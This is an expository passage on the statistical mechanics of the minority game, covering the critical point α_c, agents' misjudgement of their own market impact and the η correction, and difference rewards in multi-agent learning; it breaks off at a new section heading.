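Above α_c, H has a single minimum, which is positive, and the group ends up in the same state whatever scores the agents start with. As more agents join, H falls and a larger share of them settle on one strategy each, so both parts of σ² per agent fall.

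When α is slightly above α_c, H is proportional to (α − α_c)², so it falls smoothly to zero at α_c. The susceptibility becomes infinite there, so a tiny disturbance can greatly change the group's behavior.

Counting shows why this happens where it does. *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game* points out that H = 0 requires A to average zero after each pattern, which makes P equations. Only agents who are not frozen can adjust their m_i to satisfy them. If φ is the share of frozen agents, there are N(1 − φ) adjustable numbers, and these are just enough when N(1 − φ) = P, or

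α_c = 1 − φ

In the replica solution, the fraction of agents who are not frozen, 1 − φ, is erf(z). Setting α = erf(z) in the formula for the asymmetric phase gives e^(−z²)/(√π z) + erf(z) = 2, so z ≈ 0.31 and α_c ≈ 0.3374. With 101 agents at this point, about 67 are frozen and the other 34 adjust to about 34 patterns.

The same condition follows from analysing whether the group returns to its long-run state after a disturbance. In *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, De Martino and Marsili calculated how strongly the scores of unfrozen agents pull back towards that state. The weakest pull is proportional to (1 − √((1 − φ)/α))², which is zero exactly when α = 1 − φ.

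Later researchers used the infinite susceptibility to identify similar transitions in other versions of the game. *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* (2007) links the infinite susceptibility to a geometric picture of how agents learn. For a large class of variants, the group can reach an unpredictable phase only if that picture holds for a finite fraction of the agents.

Below α_c, there are more adjustable numbers than equations and H remains zero, so the loss comes entirely from agents switching between strategies. As α approaches zero, Q also approaches zero and σ²/N approaches 1/2. If agents tossed coins to choose between their strategies, the group would lose N/2 points per round from the fixed imbalance Ω and another N/2 from switching. In this limit, slow learners avoid the loss from the imbalance but still lose N/2 from switching.

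Marsili and colleagues compared the theory with simulations of 101 agents, averaged over 100 sets of random strategies. The results agreed above α_c, but well below it, agents who always used their top-scoring strategy lost far more than the theory predicts because of the crowding cycle. A direct numerical search for the minimum of H agreed with the theory in both phases. The solution for small α therefore describes slow learners, and fast learning needs a separate treatment.

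### Starting scores matter below α_c

When H = 0 has many solutions, the starting scores decide which one the group reaches. In the five-agent example, A averages zero after both patterns if m_3 = 1/2, m_5 = −1/2 and the others are 0, and also if m_3 = 0.8, m_5 = −0.2, m_1 = m_2 = −0.2 and m_4 = 0.2. Slow learners whose starting scores put them in either state would stay there, since neither of an agent's strategies would gain on the other. The volatility is 3 in the first state and 2.76 in the second. The solutions form one connected set, so one can move gradually from the first state to the second without leaving H = 0.

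Agents 1 and 2 show why the starting scores have a lasting effect. Their strategies differ in the same way, so their score gaps change by the same amount in every round. If agent 1 begins with a preference for its first strategy and agent 2 does not, the difference between their gaps never changes. In a larger group, P patterns move N gaps, and each pattern can move them only along one fixed line, so at least N − P combinations of the gaps never change. Above α_c this no longer matters, because the gaps of frozen agents grow without limit and there are fewer remaining agents than patterns.

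In the simplest case there are no patterns, and agents learn directly whether to choose +1 or −1. *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets* shows that every agent's gap then shifts by the same amount until A averages zero, so the differences between agents never change. If all agents begin with equal scores and learn slowly, they end up choosing +1 or −1 with equal probability, and σ² = N. If their starting scores vary, some agents lean towards +1 and others towards −1, and σ² is lower.

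The same is true with patterns. In *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*, Marsili and Challet found that the more strongly agents prefer one of their strategies at the start, the smaller the volatility. With extremely strong preferences, σ²/N falls in proportion to α as α approaches zero, so the total loss stays constant as more agents join a game with a fixed number of patterns. With equal starting scores, σ²/N rises to 1/2 instead. Agents with strong preferences rarely switch strategies, so they add little random variation to A.

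The replica calculation needs a rule for choosing among these states. Marsili and colleagues add a very small term to H that favors low values of Q, then let the term shrink to zero. This picks the state closest to the one in which every agent uses its strategies equally often, and they assume that agents with equal starting scores reach it. The rule is a good approximation but cannot be exact, because it places some agents at exactly m = +1 or −1, and an agent whose score gap stays finite can only come close to these values.

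### How exact the solution is

The solution is exact in the physicists' sense. It applies in the limit where N and P go to infinity at a fixed ratio, so small groups deviate from it, especially near α_c. The least rigorous step extends a formula for whole numbers of copies to n = 0, because a function's values at whole numbers alone do not determine its values in between. The calculation does not prove that this extension is correct, but the results agree with simulations.

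Researchers later found a method that doesn't use replicas. *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games* describes a "batch" version of the game in which agents update their scores after averaging over all patterns. This version also avoids the question of how to go from single rounds to continuous time.

That question matters for the Lyapunov argument, which replaces random score changes with their averages. Other physicists objected that some randomness remains even in a very large group. Marsili and Challet accepted this in *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game* and concluded that H is strictly a Lyapunov function only in the limit of very small Γ. At larger Γ, agents' probabilities of choosing each strategy keep fluctuating.

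The minima of H still give the agents' average choices, whatever path the group takes. Once the group has settled, all the strategies an agent still uses must gain points at the same average rate, or the agent would drift towards the faster ones. Any strategy it has abandoned must gain points no faster than these. Marsili and Challet showed that the same conditions define the minimum of H when the frequencies with which each agent uses its strategies are non-negative and add up to 1.

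The formula for σ² also requires that agents pick their strategies independently. This holds above α_c, where σ² does not depend on Γ. Below α_c, the agents' fluctuations are correlated, because the gaps can move in only P directions. The correlations add a third term to σ² that grows with Γ and is negligible only for slow learners. Marsili and Challet also assumed that the strength of the random fluctuations is constant over time and the same for every pattern. Their simulations supported this, but they could not prove it in general.

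### Why more strategies can hurt the group

Marsili and colleagues repeated the calculation for agents with more than two strategies. Numerically, the critical value came out very close to

α_c(S) ≈ 0.3374 + (S − 2)/2

This gives about 0.84 for three strategies and 1.34 for four. Marsili and colleagues thought the formula might be exact but could not prove it. *Generating functional analysis of batch minority games with arbitrary strategy numbers* later derived exact equations for the batch game with any finite number of strategies, from which one can calculate the transition.

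The counting argument helps explain the increase. An agent that uses n of its strategies has n − 1 free frequencies, because the frequencies must add up to 1. At the critical point, the total number of free frequencies across all agents equals the number of equations, P, so α_c is the average of n − 1. Agents with more strategies use more of them, on average a little over half at large S, so they can remove the predictability from more patterns.

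An individual agent has reason to want more strategies when the game is predictable. To an outside observer, the average gain of a random strategy has mean zero and variance H/P. The best of many strategies is therefore better than the best of two, and its expected gain grows roughly as the square root of 2H ln(S)/P.

The benefit is usually a smaller loss and seldom a profit. *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game* estimates that H/P is at most about 0.1 in the standard game with two strategies per agent. At that value, the gains of random strategies have a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an agent's own impact reduces its gain by 1 point per round. To offset this, an agent would need more than 750 strategies, even if it always used the best one.

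If every agent acquires more strategies, however, predictability can disappear. Suppose there are as many patterns as agents (α = 1). With two or three strategies each, α is above α_c and some predictability remains. With four, α_c is 1.34, so the group is in the symmetric phase, where no number of strategies would give an agent an advantage.

Marsili and colleagues found that σ²/N falls moderately as S increases, as long as α remains above α_c(S). Beyond that point, it rises again towards the coin-tossing level. The reason is the general form of the volatility formula,

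σ²/N ≈ H/N + 1 − G

where G is the sum of the squared frequencies with which an agent uses its strategies, averaged over all agents. An agent that always uses one strategy has G = 1, while one that divides its time equally among S strategies has G = 1/S. Once H is zero, more strategies cannot remove any more predictability. They only give agents more alternatives to switch between, so G falls and σ²/N approaches 1, with a difference of order 1/S.

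Marsili and colleagues compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more of a shared resource until it is exhausted. Here the resource is the predictability of A. Each agent wants more strategies to exploit it, but when all agents have them, no predictability is left and they lose more than before.

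## How an agent's own impact distorts the payoffs it sees (1999–2000)

A price taker often keeps switching between two strategies even when one of them is better, because it overrates whichever strategy it is not using.

In a five-agent game, four agents split evenly between the two sides and the fifth plays +1, so A = +1 and the fifth agent loses 1. As a price taker, it treats A as fixed and credits its unused strategy, which would have played −1, with a gain of 1. But playing −1 would have made A = −1, and the agent would still have lost 1. Its scores now favor the unused strategy by 2 points, even though the two strategies were equally bad.

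The size of the error doesn't depend on what the other agents do. Let B again be the sum of their choices, and suppose the agent plays a while its unused strategy gives −a. The price taker credits the unused strategy with aA = 1 + aB, but playing it would have earned −1 + aB, so the credit is 2 points too high. When the two strategies give the same choice, the credit is correct. Two random strategies disagree on about half of the patterns, so a price taker overrates its unused strategy by about 1 point per round on average.

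Challet and colleagues express this as the difference between a strategy's *virtual gain*, which an outside observer would calculate for it without playing, and its *real gain*, which an agent earns by using it. The real gain is lower by 1. Marsili and colleagues remark that an agent whose strategies start to do badly as soon as it uses them might blame Murphy's law. Another explanation they give is that its rationality lies "below the level of common sense".

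### Why such a small impact does not wash out

De Martino and Marsili explain that economists usually justify price taking by saying that one agent among many adds very little to total demand. Marsili and colleagues add that people who work out investment strategies or price financial assets also usually treat prices as if their own trades did not move them.

The minority game seems at first to support this. When a group of 101 agents who choose by coin toss grows a hundredfold, the typical size of A rises from about 10 to about 100, while each agent still contributes only 1.

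A single round tells an agent almost nothing. Its payoff is −σ²/N on average, with a spread of about σ around that average. For 101 coin-tossers, that is an average of −1 with a spread of about 10. But agents add up scores over many rounds. Over P rounds, the effect of an agent's own impact on the gap between its two scores becomes comparable to the effect of everyone else's choices:

1. Because of the agent's own impact, the strategy in use falls behind the other by 1 point per round on average. Over P = αN rounds, this handicap adds up to αN points.
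2. The other agents' choices change the gap only when the two strategies disagree, which is about half the time. They then shift it by 2B, sometimes up and sometimes down.
3. B varies almost as much as A, so the average square of these shifts is about ½ × 4σ² = 2σ² per round. If the shifts are independent, they add up to about √(2αN) × σ over P rounds.
4. For a given α, σ is proportional to √N. The shifts in step 3 therefore add up to something proportional to N, as the handicap does.

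With 101 agents and 34 patterns, the handicap adds up to 34 points. If the other agents toss coins, σ is about 10 and their choices move the gap by about 83 points, so the handicap is about 0.41 times that movement. With 10,100 agents and 3,400 patterns, the handicap is 3,400 points and the movement is about 8,300, so the ratio is still 0.41. If the 101 agents are slow learners, who coordinate well at this value of α, σ is only about 3.4 and the other agents' choices move the gap by about 28 points, which is less than the handicap.

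This is only an order-of-magnitude argument. It treats the other agents' choices as fresh random numbers in every round, although they depend on the pattern and gradually respond to what the agent does. It also covers only P rounds. Over much longer times, the handicap grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while chance shifts grow only as the square root of that number. A lasting difference in quality between the two strategies can still outweigh the handicap, because it also adds up every round.

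De Martino and Marsili give the same reason in terms of averages. A is of order √N in any one round, but its effect on a score, averaged over all P patterns, is only of order 1, as is the effect of the agent's own choice.

Physicists already knew of a similar effect in spin glasses. The simplest theory predicts how one atom behaves by adding up the influences of all the others on it. But the atom has itself affected those others, so part of the total is its own influence coming back. Each single influence is tiny, but the returning part matters because it always pushes the atom the way it already points, while the other atoms push in varying directions. A correct theory subtracts the returning part, which physicists call the Onsager reaction term. In a footnote to *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*, De Martino and Marsili compare this returning influence with the impact of an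 agent's own choice in the game.

However, the returning influence in the magnet makes the atom's present direction look better supported than it is, while the agent's own choice in the game makes its present strategy look worse.

### The impact correction η

An agent can correct the error by allowing for its own choice when it scores its strategies. Let a be the choice the agent made and a_s the choice that strategy s would have given. The score of strategy s then changes in each round by

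−a_s [A − η(a − a_s)]

where η is the *impact correction*, the extent to which the agent allows for its own impact. With η = 0 this is the price taker's rule. With η = 1, the bracket contains the value that A would have had if the agent had used strategy s, so the score changes by exactly the payoff that s would have earned. Marsili and colleagues call agents of the first kind naive and agents of the second kind sophisticated. Both learn from experience in the same way, and they differ only in how they judge what they did not do.

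For the strategy in use, a − a_s is zero, so the correction has no effect. For an unused strategy that gives the opposite choice, the correction subtracts 2η points. In the five-agent example, a price taker credits the unused strategy with +1. An agent with η = 0.5 credits it with 0, and an agent with η = 1 credits it with −1, which is what the strategy would have earned if the agent had used it.

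To apply this rule, an agent must know the size of A. In the original game, agents learn only which side won, so an agent on the losing side cannot tell whether the other side won by a single agent, in which case switching would have changed the winner.

Marsili and colleagues therefore use a simpler rule that requires no more information than price taking does. The agent scores its strategies as a price taker would and then adds η points to the one it has just used. With η = 1, this bonus is wrong in nearly every single round but right on average:

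- When the two strategies disagree, the unused one gets 2 points too many, and the bonus makes up only 1 of them.
- When they agree, neither strategy deserves an advantage, but the bonus still gives the used one an extra point.

The two errors are equally common and cancel out. De Martino and Marsili show that, over time, the two rules change the gaps between scores in the same way, so they lead to the same long-run behavior.

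### How often the agent uses each strategy

Marsili and colleagues calculated how η affects a single agent, assuming that the statistics of the other agents' choices stay the same. Let r_s be the average gain of strategy s against the other agents' choices alone, and let f_s be the fraction of rounds in which the agent uses s. In those rounds, the agent's own impact reduces its average gain to r_s − 1.

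1. In rounds when the agent uses strategy s, the score changes by r_s − 1 on average. In other rounds it changes by r_s − η.
2. Overall, the score changes by r_s − η − (1 − η) f_s per round. As long as η is below 1, the more the agent uses a strategy, the worse that strategy's record looks.
3. As shown earlier, the scores of all the strategies the agent still uses change at the same rate in the long run.
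4. With two strategies, setting the two rates equal gives f_1 = ½ + (r_1 − r_2)/(2(1 − η)).
5. If this comes to 1 or more, the agent always uses strategy 1. That happens when r_1 − r_2 is at least 1 − η.

For example, suppose r_1 = 0.3 and r_2 = 0.1. A price taker that used each strategy half the time would see the first score fall by 0.2 per round and the second by 0.4, so it would shift towards the first. If it used only the first, that score would fall by 0.7 per round while the other rose by 0.1, so it would soon switch back. The two scores fall at the same rate when it uses the first, better strategy 60% of the time.

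| η | Share of rounds with the better strategy | Change per round in the better strategy's score | Real payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.30 | −0.78 |
| 0.5 | 70% | −0.55 | −0.76 |
| 0.8 | 100% | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| 1 | 100% | −0.70 | −0.70 |

The price taker loses 0.78 points per round, but its scores show a loss of 0.30. As η rises, the agent's scores become more accurate and it uses its better strategy more often.

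With two strategies in use, the average payoff is

u = (r_1 + r_2)/2 − 1 + (r_1 − r_2)²/(2(1 − η))

Only the last term contains η, and that term grows as η approaches 1. Once the agent always uses the better strategy, its payoff stays at r_1 − 1. With the correction, the agent's own impact no longer distorts its comparison of the strategies, but it still lowers the agent's payoff.

The same holds with more strategies. For a given number of strategies in use, the payoff again contains a term that grows with η. A strategy drops out when its share of the rounds reaches zero, so the payoff does not jump at that point and never falls as η rises towards 1. Suppose the agent also holds a third strategy with r_3 = −0.1. A price taker would then use its three strategies in 53%, 33% and 13% of rounds and lose 0.82 per round, 0.04 more than with two strategies. The third strategy drops out at η = 0.4,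 and above that the agent behaves as if it had only the first two.

When η is above 1, the relation in step 2 reverses, and using a strategy makes its record look better. The agent ends up using a single strategy, but which one can depend on starting scores and chance. In the example with two strategies, the worse one can keep its lead when η is above 1.2. An agent that started with it would then keep using it and lose 0.9 per round instead of 0.7.

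Marsili and Challet state that when each agent has its own correction η, an agent's payoff rises as its η increases from 0 to 1. An agent therefore benefits from allowing for its impact even if nobody else does. The gain for a single agent may be modest, as in the example, and what happens when all agents do this is a separate question.

### What switching costs

Another formula from Challet and colleagues, for agents with two strategies when α is above α_c, shows where the price taker's hidden loss comes from. If an agent keeps switching, its average payoff equals the rate at which its two scores both change, minus k(1 − m²), which is also the amount its switching adds to the volatility. As before, k is the share of patterns on which its strategies disagree, and m is the long-run average of s.

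The agent in the example uses one strategy in 60% of rounds and the other in 40%, so m = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With k = ½, the switching cost is ½ × 0.96 = 0.48. Its scores fall by 0.30 per round, so its real loss is 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 per round.

A frozen agent loses no payoff to switching. Its payoff also contains a positive term that measures how well its strategy exploits the predictability of A. In simulations with 64 patterns at α = 0.5, frozen agents earned more on average than agents who switched, and individual agents' payoffs matched the formula.

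Freezing would not help every agent, however. In the example, an agent that froze on the worse of its two strategies would lose 0.9, more than the price taker loses by mixing them.

### Imagined and real gains from more strategies

The distinction between virtual and real gains matters most for an agent with many strategies, because it has many records to compare. Challet and colleagues calculated how well an agent with S′ strategies would do if it joined a game between ordinary agents. The result depends almost entirely on H/P, the predictability per pattern, because the virtual gains of random strategies have a standard deviation of √(H/P).

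At H/P = 0.1, about the highest value in the standard game, a price taker would need more than about 2,400 strategies to make a profit. That is over three times as many as an agent that always used its best strategy would need, because the price taker also uses worse ones. Its scores, however, would show a profit with just over 8 strategies. A price taker with 100 strategies would therefore see the scores of the strategies it uses rise steadily while it lost points.

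An agent needs fewer strategies to profit when the game is more predictable, as it is when some participants never adapt. When H/P = 0.5, eight strategies are just enough for an agent that always uses its best one. The best of eight draws from a bell curve averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.42 × √0.5 is just over 1, the loss from the agent's own impact. When H/P = 1, four strategies are enough.

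Challet and colleagues' formulas agreed well with their simulations at H/P = 0.5 and H/P = 1. The virtual gain was always larger than the real one. The price taker's real gain was slightly lower than that of an agent using only its best strategy, and it grew with S′ in the same way. Price takers used more strategies as S′ rose, but far from all of them, and they used fewer when the game was more predictable. The figures for H/P = 0.1 come from the formulas alone, because testing them would have required larger groups than the team could simulate.

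An agent whose table is not random can do much better. A newcomer that knows ⟨A|μ⟩, the average of A after each pattern, and always chooses the opposite sign gains the average size of ⟨A|μ⟩, minus 1 for its own impact. In the earlier example, where A averages +4 after one pattern and −2 after the other, the newcomer would gain (4 + 2)/2 = 3 per round if it had no impact. Once it plays, the averages become +3 and −1, so it gains 2, and the predictability H falls from 10 to 5.

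In a large group above α_c, ⟨A|μ⟩ is of order √N, so this newcomer would hardly notice its own impact of 1. But ordinary agents choose from a few random tables, which fit some patterns and miss others. Their virtual gains are therefore of order 1 however large the group is, and an agent's own impact is as large as the gains it is comparing.

The calculation for the newcomer ignores the other agents' reactions. In simulations with 101 agents, these reactions made little difference to H except near α_c, but they do reduce the loss from impact, which is exactly 1 when the others don't react. Challet and colleagues showed that agents who hold only one strategy and never adapt lose an average of 1/(1 + χ) per round, where χ is the susceptibility. With few such agents, the loss is about 0.69 at α = 2.7 and about 0.37 at α = 0.82, because the other agents learn to offset part of what the fixed agents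 do. At α_c, where χ is infinite, the loss is zero.

### Rewarding each agent for its own contribution

At about the same time, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center took the opposite approach to the bar problem, designing the agents' rewards so that a group of selfish learners would achieve a goal set from outside. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) sets out two properties that a good reward should have. First, an agent should never be able to raise its own reward by a change that harms the group, and a system that meets this condition is called *factored*. Second, the reward should have high *learnability*, meaning that it should depend strongly on the agent's own actions compared with everyone else's.

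Giving every agent the group's total reward G satisfies the first condition but not the second, because each agent's effect on G is hard to detect among the others' effects. Wolpert and colleagues proposed rewarding each agent with the difference between G and what G would have been without that agent. They called this the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never lived. The subtracted part does not depend on what the agent does, so any change in the agent's action changes its reward and G by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other agents. Researchers who train groups of learning agents now usually call such rewards *difference rewards*, which Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues write "capture an agent's contribution to the system's performance".

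In the minority game, the group's total payoff is G = −A². Without agent i, it would be −(A − a_i)². The difference reward is therefore

−A² + (A − a_i)² = 1 − 2a_i A = 2u_i + 1

where u_i = −a_i A is the agent's ordinary payoff. For example, suppose the other agents' choices add up to 2. If agent i plays −1, then A = 1 and it earns 1. The group loses 1 instead of the 4 it would lose without agent i, so the agent contributes 3. If it plays +1, then A = 3 and it loses 3. The group loses 9 instead of 4, so the agent's contribution is −5. Both contributions equal 2u_i + 1.

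The minority game's payoff is thus already a difference reward, apart from a constant and a factor of 2. An agent that raises its own payoff while the others keep their choices also reduces the group's loss. Price takers still harm the group because they misjudge what their other strategies would have earned.

The subtraction removes a lot of noise. Since A = a_i + B, the group's total −A² equals −1 − 2a_i B − B². If the 100 other agents toss coins, the term that depends on agent i's choice is typically about 20 in size, while B² varies by about 140 from round to round. The agent's own payoff does not include B².

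Wolpert and colleagues tested three kinds of reward in a version of El Farol with 168 agents, who each chose one of seven nights every week. A night with x visitors was worth x e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest at six visitors. Each agent estimated its reward for each night using only the weeks in which it had picked that night, and it chose nights with higher estimates more often. Agents received the group's total for the week, an equal share of their own night's value, or the difference reward.

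The equal share seems fair, but it attracts people to nights that are already full, as these values for a single night show:

| Visitors, including the agent | Value of the night | Equal share | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.21 | 0.37 | +0.03 |
| 7 | 2.18 | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| 24 | 0.44 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 132 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With equal shares, a seventh visitor still gains 0.31, although the night is worth less with seven people than with six. In a typical run, agents rewarded this way spread evenly, with about 24 on every night, and the group earned 3.25 per week. With difference rewards, six agents came on each of six nights, the remaining 132 all came on the seventh, and the group earned 13.05. The 132 had no reason to move, because a seventh visitor on one of the good nights would have received a negative reward. They received nothing, but the goal was to maximize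 the group's total, regardless of how evenly agents shared it.

Agents who received the group's total also reached the best result eventually, but much more slowly. When all nights counted equally, they needed about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with difference rewards. When only one night had any value, they needed 1,250 weeks, five times as long. They also had to know the attendance on all seven nights, while an agent could work out its difference reward from the attendance on its own night. As the number of agents grew, rewarding them with the group's total worked less and less well, while difference rewards worked about as well as before.

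Unlike agents in the minority game, these agents learned only from the nights they attended, so they could not make the price taker's error. The tests therefore support rewarding agents for their own contribution, but they do not show what happens when agents misjudge the options they did not take.

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer later introduced the *aristocrat utility*, which compares the agent's action with its average action instead of with its absence. In their experiments, it and a new version of the wonderful life utility did better than the earlier rewards, and much better than a standard remedy from economics that makes agents bear the costs they impose on others. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of all difference rewards under certain approximations,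 but the wonderful life utility is easier to calculate.

In the minority game, A is a simple sum, so an agent can find its contribution by subtracting one number. In more complicated systems, finding an agent's contribution requires working out what would have happened without it. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), a simulator replays one step of a fire without the water or other suppression that a given agent applied. A method known as COMA needs less computation because it learns to estimate the comparison from experience instead of running the extra simulation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to collaborating language models, partly to discourage some of them from relying on the others' work.

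Removing an agent can also create a situation that never occurs in practice. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several agents each examine one region of a medical image and another agent combines their findings into a report. When the researchers removed one agent's findings, the combining agent had to write from a kind of input it did not receive in normal use. The difference in reward therefore depended on both what the missing agent had contributed and how well the combining agent handled the gap.

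## What happens to the group when agents allow for their own impact (2000)

An agent that allows for its own impact earns more even if no other agent does the same. When every agent does so, each one's opponents also behave differently, so the calculation for a single agent no longer determines the outcome. Marsili and colleagues solved the problem for the whole group, and Marsili and Challet worked through a simpler version.

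### The game without patterns

In the simpler version there is only one pattern (P = 1) and there are no tables. Each agent learns directly whether to choose +1 or −1. Let D_i now be agent i's score for +1 minus its score for −1, and let m_i be its average choice. With the impact correction η, the gap changes in each round by

−2(A − ηa_i)

Suppose that 100 agents start with equal scores, and 53 of them happen to choose +1 in the first round, so A = 6. If they are price takers, every agent's gap falls by 12. If η = 0.5, the gap falls by 11 for agents who chose +1 and by 13 for those who chose −1. The aggregate changes every gap by the same amount, while the η term favors the action each agent just chose.

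To find where this leads, divide the scores by N and measure time in units of N rounds. If agents learn slowly, the gap then changes at the average rate −2(⟨A⟩ − ηm_i), where ⟨A⟩ is the sum of all the m_i. This is the downhill slope, with respect to m_i, of

H_η = ⟨A⟩² − η Σ_i m_i²

Since m_i rises with the gap, H_η never rises, by the same reasoning as for H, so the group settles at a minimum of H_η. For η between 0 and 1 and an even number of agents, the minima can be found in three steps.

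1. Suppose two agents are still mixing their choices, and m_1 is at least as large as m_2. Raise m_1 and lower m_2 by the same small amount ε. This leaves ⟨A⟩ unchanged and increases m_1² + m_2² by at least 2ε², so H_η falls. No state with two mixing agents can be a minimum.
2. If only one agent is mixing, the fixed choices of the others add up to an odd number. The agent lowers H_η by always opposing that number, so it stops mixing too.
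3. If all choices are fixed but one side is larger, A is at least 2 in size. This outweighs η, so the scores of agents on the larger side drift towards the other choice.

In a group of 100 slow learners with equal starting scores, price takers keep choosing at random, so σ² = 100. If the agents instead allow for their own impact, with any η between 0 and 1, 50 end up always choosing +1 and 50 always choosing −1, so σ² = 0. Nobody can gain by leaving this even split, because an agent who switched alone would make A = ±2 and lose 2 points.

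The even split was also possible for price takers, but they have no reason to move between it and the coin-tossing state because ⟨A⟩ = 0 in both. The η term breaks this tie.

Even a very small η is enough to divide the group, but slowly. Near the coin-tossing state, differences between agents grow at a rate proportional to η, so a group with η = 0.01 takes about 100 times as long to divide as one with η = 1. The division also depends on slow learning, because if all agents always took the top-scoring choice, they would usually all join the same side after an uneven first round. The η term would then change all their score gaps equally and never separate them.

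With 101 agents, 100 of them divide evenly and the last one loses 1 point whichever side it picks. Marsili and Challet show that this last agent tosses a coin if η is below 1 and sticks to one side if η is above 1; σ² = 1 in both cases.

### The full game

With patterns and tables, the same steps lead to a similar function. Consider an agent with two strategies. In a round where they disagree, the correction takes 2η points from the unused one. Agent i's strategies disagree on a share k_i of the patterns, so over one unit of rescaled time the correction adds 2ηk_i m_i to the gap between its scores. The gap therefore changes at the rate

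dD_i/dτ = −∂H/∂m_i + 2ηk_i m_i = −∂H_η/∂m_i

where

H_η = H + η Σ_i k_i (1 − m_i²)

Setting every k_i to 1 gives the game without patterns, up to a constant that does not affect the minima. As before, H_η never rises when agents learn slowly. Marsili and colleagues proved this for any number of strategies and any set of tables, even when agents have different learning rates.

H_η equals the predictability H when η = 0 and the volatility σ² = H + Σ k_i (1 − m_i²) when η = 1. Price takers follow the slope of H, and the full correction adds exactly the term that turns this into the slope of σ². Agents who score their strategies correctly thus reduce the group's total loss, although each looks only at its own payoffs.

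At η = 1 the agents also stop mixing strategies. If the other agents' behavior is held constant, σ² changes linearly as one agent shifts from always using its first strategy to always using its second. σ² is therefore at least as low at one end as anywhere in between, so its minima lie where every agent uses a single strategy. The second part of σ² is then zero, and σ² = H. All the remaining loss is predictable, because A takes the same value every time a given pattern appears.

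### Why selfish agents help the group

The agents' interests coincide with the group's because of how the payoffs are defined. If one agent switches sides while the others stay put, its difference reward, 2u_i + 1, changes by as much as the group's total payoff, −A². Its own payoff, u_i, therefore changes by half as much. When the switch raises the total, the agent gets half of the increase and the other agents share the rest.

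Game theorists call such a game an *exact potential game*. When an agent changes its own choice, its gain or loss equals the change in a single function, the potential, which is the same for all agents. Kets derives the same property from a theorem of Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, which states that every finite congestion game has an exact potential. The minority game is a congestion game, in which players choose among shared facilities and a player's payoff depends only on how many others use the same one.

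In a game with a potential, agents who switch one at a time, and only when they gain, eventually stop switching. Suppose 76 agents choose +1 and 25 choose −1, so A = 51. If agents in the majority switch one at a time, each switch benefits the agent who makes it and reduces |A| by 2. After 25 switches the split is 51 to 50, and nobody can gain by switching.

Price takers do not stop there, because the 51 agents on the losing side overrate the other choice. Agents who each try to improve their own payoff also fail to settle if many of them switch at once, as in the crowding cycle. The potential argument covers changes by one agent at a time, so it applies to learners only if they adjust gradually.

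The argument extends to tables by averaging over patterns. Challet and colleagues used it to show that σ² also falls under the *replicator dynamic*, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than average. Slow learners with η = 1 follow the same equations, except for their speed. The end state is a minimum only in the sense that no agent can improve on it alone, and a coordinated change by several agents might still reduce the loss.

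### Gradual above α_c, sudden below it

Marsili and colleagues found that when α is above α_c, σ²/N falls smoothly as η rises from 0 to 1. When α is below α_c, σ²/N drops by a finite amount as soon as η exceeds zero.

Marsili and colleagues tested this with 101 agents, two strategies each, and either 64 patterns (α ≈ 0.63) or 8 (α ≈ 0.079). They compared simulations of the game with a direct numerical search for the minimum of H_η. The two methods agreed well for η between about −0.2 and 0.5 but differed somewhat outside that range, which the researchers attributed to the small size of the group.

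The equations for price takers extend to other values of η. Heimel and De Martino, in *Broken ergodicity and memory in the minority game*, derived them without replicas, for the batch version of the game. In the notation used earlier, with w = 1 − η(1 + χ), they are

αw² = 2z²(1 + Q) and 1/(1 + χ) = 1 − erf(z)/(αw)

Setting η = 0 makes w = 1 and gives back the earlier formulas for the asymmetric phase. To use them, choose z, calculate Q and w, and then find η from the definition of w. The predictability is H/N = ½(1 + Q)/(1 + χ)², and σ²/N = H/N + (1 − Q)/2 as before. For 101 agents and 64 patterns, this gives:

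| η | Frozen agents | H/N | σ²/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 11% | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 54% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.07 | 66% | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.14 | 78% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.21 | 89% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.29 to 1 | 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

As agents give more weight to their own impact, from η = 0 to η = 0.29, the group's loss falls from about 22 points per round to about 9. The values above η ≈ 0.07 are approximate because the simplest replica solution fails there. H, the predictability an outsider could exploit, rises slightly over the same range. Price takers (η = 0) are therefore less predictable as a group, but they lose more because they keep switching strategies.

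With 8 patterns, the same theory gives σ²/N ≈ 0.46 for price takers who learn slowly, and reducing η to −0.5 hardly changes this. For any η above zero, the theory gives σ²/N = 0 in a very large group. A group of 101 cannot reach zero, because a group with an odd number of agents always loses at least 1 point per round.

In simulations of agents who always used their top-scoring strategy, Marsili and Challet found that σ²/N fell by a factor of more than 100 at η = 0. Without the correction, the crowding cycle makes such agents lose far more than slow learners. The correction ends the cycle by freezing most agents. The gap between a frozen agent's strategy scores keeps growing, so one round's result can no longer make it switch.

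With a more refined replica calculation, De Martino and Marsili found that σ²/N falls to zero only when α is below about 0.09. In that range, it falls to zero for every positive η, however small. Between 0.09 and α_c, some loss remains.

The effect is even stronger if the pattern is the real record of past winners. When each agent sticks to one strategy, a given record always leads to the same winner and so to the same next record, which means the sequence must eventually repeat. In simulations, the number of patterns in the repeating cycle grew only as √P, as the typical cycle length does if each pattern leads to another chosen at random. The agents then have far fewer patterns to deal with, so the effective α and the loss both fall. Random patterns don't give this extra gain, because every pattern keeps coming up.

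### Why the drop is sudden

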